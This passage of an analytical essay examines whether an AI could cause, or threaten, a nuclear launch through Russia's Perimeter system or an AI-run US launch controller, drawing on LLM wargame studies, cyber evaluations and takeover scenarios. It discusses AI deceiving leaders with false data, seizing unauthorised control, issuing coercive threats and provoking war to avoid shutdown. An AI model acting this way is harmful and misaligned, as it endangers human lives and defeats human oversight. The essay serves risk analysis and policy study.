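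An AI that holds the decision changes the problem. The launch then needs no false explosion and no lost contact, because the system's own assessment counts as the evidence. If the AI is itself hostile, it can simply give the order. If it is not, an outsider that corrupted it would have the same power. It does not even have to be hostile, since a system whose goals or judgement were slightly wrong in some unforeseen crisis could launch while doing what it took to be its job. (If the unsourced reports of AI software inside Perimeter are right, some of this applies there as well, but only once someone has switched the system on.)

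People still have a role on this path, but it comes earlier. Engineers have to train the system, testers have to approve it, and a government has to put it into service. They would have years rather than the minutes an officer has, and they could ask for more evidence at any point. But a mistake at that stage would stay in place for as long as the system ran. The designers could require confirmation from something the AI does not control, such as separate sensors that register explosions. That would restore Perimeter's main safeguard, but the system could no longer fire before the first warhead landed, which was the reason for proposing it.

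### How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI could weigh options in a "thoroughly unemotional manner". There was little evidence then on how a general-purpose AI system would handle a nuclear crisis, but experiments with language models have since provided some.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played the leader of one of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received them as verbal descriptions, without numbers showing how extreme each was.

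At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that Payne had added to imitate accidents. The rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more extreme than the player intended. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

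GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. This matters for the American proposal, whose purpose is to act against a deadline. But a deadline in the game was a final turn after which the losing side had lost for good, which is different from having six minutes to think. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

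The 95% figure is weak evidence about real decisions. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a player who only wanted to win had good reason to escalate. Neither side had to live with the destruction afterwards. There were also only 21 games, and newer models have replaced the three models tested.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and got very different numbers. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and put each one to eight models from American and Chinese developers. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

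The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. This combined share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Sentences stressing that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option raised it by up to 8 percentage points.

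The gap between 95% and 2% probably comes mostly from how the two studies were set up. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation, with nothing to win, while Payne's models played up to 40 turns against an opponent in a contest that rewarded escalation. A real launch system would face a situation between these two, a developing crisis with an adversary but no score.

Inconsistency is the more troubling result for anyone who wants to certify such a system. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not guarantee safety either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. There was no human comparison, so these results don't show whether experts would have been more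 consistent or more restrained.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games. Without knowing the cause, a developer cannot be confident of having trained a model not to escalate. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that has helped to restrain human leaders since 1945, in which case the lack of emotion that Lowther and McGiffin counted as an advantage is part of the problem. He also suggests that models learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

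None of these experiments tested a hostile AI, which would pursue its own goals regardless of how ordinary models behave and would have a reason to behave well during tests. They are better evidence about an AI that controls a launch decision and fires without meaning to harm the people it serves, or an AI adviser that shifts living leaders towards escalation. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could do the latter by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading them with information during a crisis. A hostile AI in the same role could do this on purpose. It would have to deceive people, but they would already be asking for its opinion.

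### Isolated equipment and growing cyber ability

Every machine signal on these paths comes from equipment that somebody might tamper with, and AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers. The clearest recent evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all its attempts. Only in April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

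GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

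The models found their own route into Zero Energy, exploiting weaknesses that the institute had not planted. The test also shows that they can complete a long attack reliably and cheaply.

It shows much less about a nuclear command post. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions, but that matters less here because a hostile AI would not be bound by another company's safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On evasion tasks, which presumably test staying undetected, the model scored only 52%, about the same as its predecessor. A command post has guards and duty officers, and an intruder they noticed might not get a second attempt.

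OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber risk is a more relevant measure. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and it now rates both Astra models Critical.

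Dedicated equipment is also less of an obstacle than it was. The nearest public test is the British institute's Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 tries, after every earlier model had failed. However, industrial controllers are commercial products with public manuals that an AI could study at length, while very few people outside Russia have seen Perimeter's equipment or software.

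Isolation helps more than secrecy, but it is not complete. Barrett treats the Dead Hand as a closed network, separate from the internet, but still counts several vulnerabilities. He mentions that a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems in 2008. Perimeter's age may once have protected it too, since simple circuits from the 1980s leave little to corrupt. But Russia replaced a control element after 2005 and, judging by the cooling plant ordered for the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, now runs a lot of electronics there. Newer equipment usually contains more software, and people have to bring in updates from outside.

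If living leaders decide whether to launch, an intruder who corrupted the warning system would still have to convince several people, who can compare its warnings with other sources. To trigger Perimeter, the intruder would need false signs of explosions and a loss of contact at the same time, during a crisis in which the leaders had switched the system on. In semi-automatic mode, an officer would also have to agree. If an AI made the decision, corrupting that one system might be enough. The AI would probably be on all the time, and it would be the hardest of these systems to isolate because it would have to take in data from satellites and radars around the world.

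## Whether causing a launch would help an AI take control

Causing a launch would not give an AI control of Russia's nuclear weapons. According to published accounts, Perimeter passes on a launch order with the codes that release the missiles. No account describes a way for its user to choose targets, hold missiles back or fire again, though the Russian military would be unlikely to disclose such features. After a false alarm, all of Russia's missiles would still be intact, so nearly every missile that received the signal might launch at once.

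An AI that captured the commanders would be in a much stronger position, because it could keep the missiles and use them as a threat for years. The AI system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would come close to that position from the day it entered service. If it turned hostile, it could wait, make threats, and choose among the responses the president had approved.

| What a hostile AI could do | By triggering Perimeter | As the AI in the American proposal | By capturing the commanders |
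|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | No way reported | Among the approved responses | Yes |
| Hold missiles back | No way reported | Yes | Yes |
| Fire again | No way reported | Yes, with the missiles left | Yes, with the missiles left |
| Threaten, then relent | Only before the launch | Yes, until somebody disconnects it | Yes, while the commanders obey |

### What an exchange would destroy

A Russian launch would very probably bring an American one, and the damage would reach the infrastructure that AI systems depend on. An article from AI Impacts, a research group, argues more generally that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself. AI systems need electricity, and people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The specialised processors in data centres last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with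 only a few key firms at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

These losses would affect an AI at different speeds. If processors last six years on average and a data centre holds a mix of ages, about a sixth of them fail each year, so an AI could keep running for some time after chip production stopped. A data centre that loses its power supply usually stops within days, when its generators run out of fuel.

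A nuclear exchange would not kill everyone, which weakens the argument somewhat. In the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of scientists traced how explosions would cause fires and affect the climate, ecosystems and society. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the main concern is soot from burning cities, which could rise above the weather and take years to come down. The committee found the most uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystems and society, where human behaviour matters. It left out radioactive fallout.

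The committee gave no death toll. energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post and so a weak source, puts other researchers' estimates at one to five billion deaths, or roughly one in eight to three in five people. Much of that range depends on food. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the longer-term effects will depend crucially on how the food system adapts, for example by turning to foods that could replace lost harvests.

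Industry and electric power fall in one of the two least certain parts of the chain, so any figure for them would be mostly guesswork. Still, the locations of data centres and chip suppliers are discouraging for an AI. The United States, presumably Russia's main target, has many of the world's largest data centres. Russia has no obvious reason to hit Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, but the machines that print them come from the Netherlands, a NATO member. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discussed what would happen if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. A nuclear war would leave some of the industry's experts alive but destroy some of the machines.

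### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, released in May 2025, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis with three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

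The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways in which the researchers thought AI might bring about nuclear use:

- A government deliberately puts AI into the chain of decisions.
- AI deceives the people who decide, either with messages that make a strike seem necessary or with manipulated technical data and signals.
- AI gains unauthorised control, probably through computer networks, at a time when nuclear safeguards are weak.

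The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by any of these means. According to Vermeer, even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. He also says the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease, and they thought a large enough release of powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

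They also concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it had that goal, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people, and could keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Causing one launch takes much less. To trigger Perimeter, an AI would need false signals to reach the system at the right moment, but it would not need to survive the result.

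The finding therefore has little bearing on catastrophes short of extinction. A war that killed five billion people would not disprove RAND's hypothesis. The team also compared scenarios separately, which the report acknowledges understates what a combination could do. A disease would not have to kill more than 99 per cent of its victims if an AI could also fire nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The AI would need to aim the missiles, though, and triggering Perimeter would not let it do that.

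The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the researchers had asked the wrong question. It argued that an AI seeking power would only need to break resistance, which takes far fewer deaths than extinction, and could cause extinction later, once it was in control. The group gives the example of Rotterdam, where a German air raid in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, after which the whole country surrendered. It adds that, according to the full report, deception and unauthorised control are serious risks even though neither would cause extinction.

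This is a fair criticism of RAND's conclusion, though one commenter pointed out that the study was deliberately limited to extinction. But Rotterdam is a poor model for a Perimeter launch. The Dutch surrendered because the German army was already in the country and surrender would spare their other cities from bombing. Once Perimeter had fired, an AI would have no further attack to withhold in exchange for surrender.

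In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the political scientist Peter W. Singer writes that a leader consulting an AI about a nuclear strike, or having handed the decision to a machine, is among the least likely political outcomes. That mainly addresses RAND's first route, since an AI that feeds false data into a warning system doesn't need to be consulted. Khalin's account of an automatic mode in Perimeter also suggests that at least one state has wanted a machine able to carry out the last step, even if a person must switch it on.

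### An AI that still needs people

An AI that depends on human workers and has long-term goals has strong reasons to avoid nuclear war. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to mine the raw materials, make the chips and keep the power on. In January 2026 she wrote that AI systems clearly could not yet do this, might be able to within five years, and more likely than not would be able to within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median forecast is 50 years. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about how fast robots will become good, cheap and easy to repair.

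Cotra points out that an AI could rule without being self-sufficient if people still did the physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and gives instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, though he thinks it would need tens of millions of them, spread across every mine and telephone line that still needed human workers. A nuclear war would wreck this workforce. More people than that would probably survive, but they would be hungry, often in the wrong places, and cut off from the networks through which the AI could direct them.

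Causing a launch might make more sense to an AI that expects to lose everything by waiting, perhaps because people are about to switch it off or a rival AI is about to overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, suggest that an early AI with many rivals might stage a global catastrophe to stop more from appearing. They think it would be in a hurry and limited to simple methods, such as provoking a nuclear war. But they say it would first need an independent source of energy and a safe location. An AI that runs in ordinary data centres has neither, so a war would probably eliminate it along with its rivals. It might still take the risk if it saw shutdown as certain.

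*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government should detect and respond to AI threats, also suggests that an AI able to automate much of AI research might begin a takeover by provoking a war between great powers. In this scenario, the AI could also research robotics and chip manufacturing to rebuild what it needs afterwards. The paper lists the war as only one possibility and does not explain how the AI would keep its computers running in the meantime.

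### An AI that could run its own industry

An AI that no longer needed people would lose less by destroying their civilisation. The researcher Carl Shulman described this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). The threat of mutual destruction deters states because their leaders do not want to die. Shulman argued that it might deter an AI much less, because training constantly creates and deletes copies of a system, so the resulting AI may not value the survival of any one copy. Hostile AIs might accept a nuclear war if some copies survived at a few remote sites with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy.

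Shulman called these sites seeds and acknowledged that with today's technology the equipment would have to be enormous, because making chips depends on global supply chains. The AI would first have to invent much more compact manufacturing. It would also have to build the sites without anyone noticing, or persuade people to build them.

Even a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to choose Perimeter. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a takeover in which the AI first gains power in one country, ruling through human puppets, then builds a robot economy there, and only then attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, drones and nuclear weapons. The AI would use the missiles to destroy hardened bunkers and anything that could retaliate. That requires careful aiming, and the AI would already have the missiles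 because it controls the country that owns them. According to the post, it is unlikely that anyone would simply put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are cautious and would fear a hack.

An AI that caused a launch through Perimeter would be sending missiles to targets Russian planners had chosen, and the other side would retaliate without regard to the AI's plans. If the AI's factories were in either country, the exchange might destroy them.

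### An AI that does not need to survive

AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. Without such goals, an AI has less reason to seek power but also less reason to avoid its own destruction. People sometimes commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI might do something similar.

Several kinds of goal could have this result. An AI might want to prevent a particular event, such as a rival's success, and not care what happens afterwards. It might want destruction itself, or an outcome that it wrongly believes a war would bring about. Nobody knows how likely any of these goals is, and most published takeover scenarios concern an AI that wants resources and has to survive long enough to use them.

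None of Perimeter's shortcomings as a weapon, such as its inability to choose targets or fire twice, would matter to such an AI. Automatic retaliation can therefore be a way to cause a catastrophe even if it is a poor tool for ruling. Self-interest also would not stop an AI that misjudged its interests, for example by expecting a limited nuclear exchange and getting a general one. A government deciding whether to automate its forces has to consider AIs that would cause a launch against their own interests as well as those that would benefit from one.

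### An AI that only threatens

Threatening a launch could give an AI power that it would lose by causing one. Shulman compared an AI that could kill most people to a nuclear superpower. He argued that governments would hesitate to bomb its server farms, much as they hesitate to attack a state that could destroy them. When Patel suggested that a government might accept enormous losses before surrendering to an AI, Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might turn out to be true. The AI could meanwhile gain time to build its own robots.

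Shulman chose biological weapons for this example because they depend least on large amounts of physical equipment. Making the same threat with somebody else's nuclear arsenal would be harder. The AI would have to convince people of four things:

- It can cause a launch.
- It will do so if they refuse its demands.
- It won't do so if they comply.
- They cannot take away its ability before the deadline.

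The first of these is hard to show with Perimeter. Someone threatening a biological attack could give a harmless demonstration, and Patel suggested using an agent that turned everybody blue. An AI cannot use Perimeter to launch a single unarmed missile as a demonstration. It could reveal secrets that only an intruder would know, but that would show the operators where to look for it.

An AI that still depends on human industry also might not carry out its threat to cause a launch, since doing so would destroy the AI too. A state can try to make such a threat believable by automating its retaliation, but an AI that triggered Perimeter could not do this, because it cannot set the system's conditions. It could hardly name a deadline unless Russian leaders had already switched the system on in a crisis, and it could not promise safety, since the system might fire by mistake after the AI's demands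 had been met.

The AI's position would be weakest on the last point. Russian leaders who believed the threat could switch Perimeter off, or return it to semi-automatic mode and tell the officers to ignore its prompts. If the system were already in semi-automatic mode, a warning to the crew might be enough, whereas in automatic mode the leaders would have to switch it off or change its mode. Automation therefore gives the AI an advantage, but a small one if a single order can remove it. Other governments would be in a worse position than Russia's leaders, because they could neither switch the system off nor confirm that Moscow had done so.

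An AI that already held the launch decision could make a far more convincing threat. Officials would know that it could order a launch, because they had built it to do so. If missile crews still had to carry out its orders, warning them would remove much of its leverage. If it commanded the missiles directly, people would have to disconnect it before it noticed, and it would be watching for such an attempt. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe two AIs that make irrevocable threats against the world and have incompatible demands. The catastrophe would follow even though both had wanted only to bargain.

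Even an unproven threat against Perimeter could do some harm. In a severe crisis, Russian leaders might fear a decapitation strike as much as they feared an intruder in the system. They would then have to choose between keeping a system they no longer trusted and switching off their guarantee of retaliation when they thought they needed it most. If they switched it off, they would have more reason to launch early at the next warning, and an AI that wanted a war could try to fake that warning.
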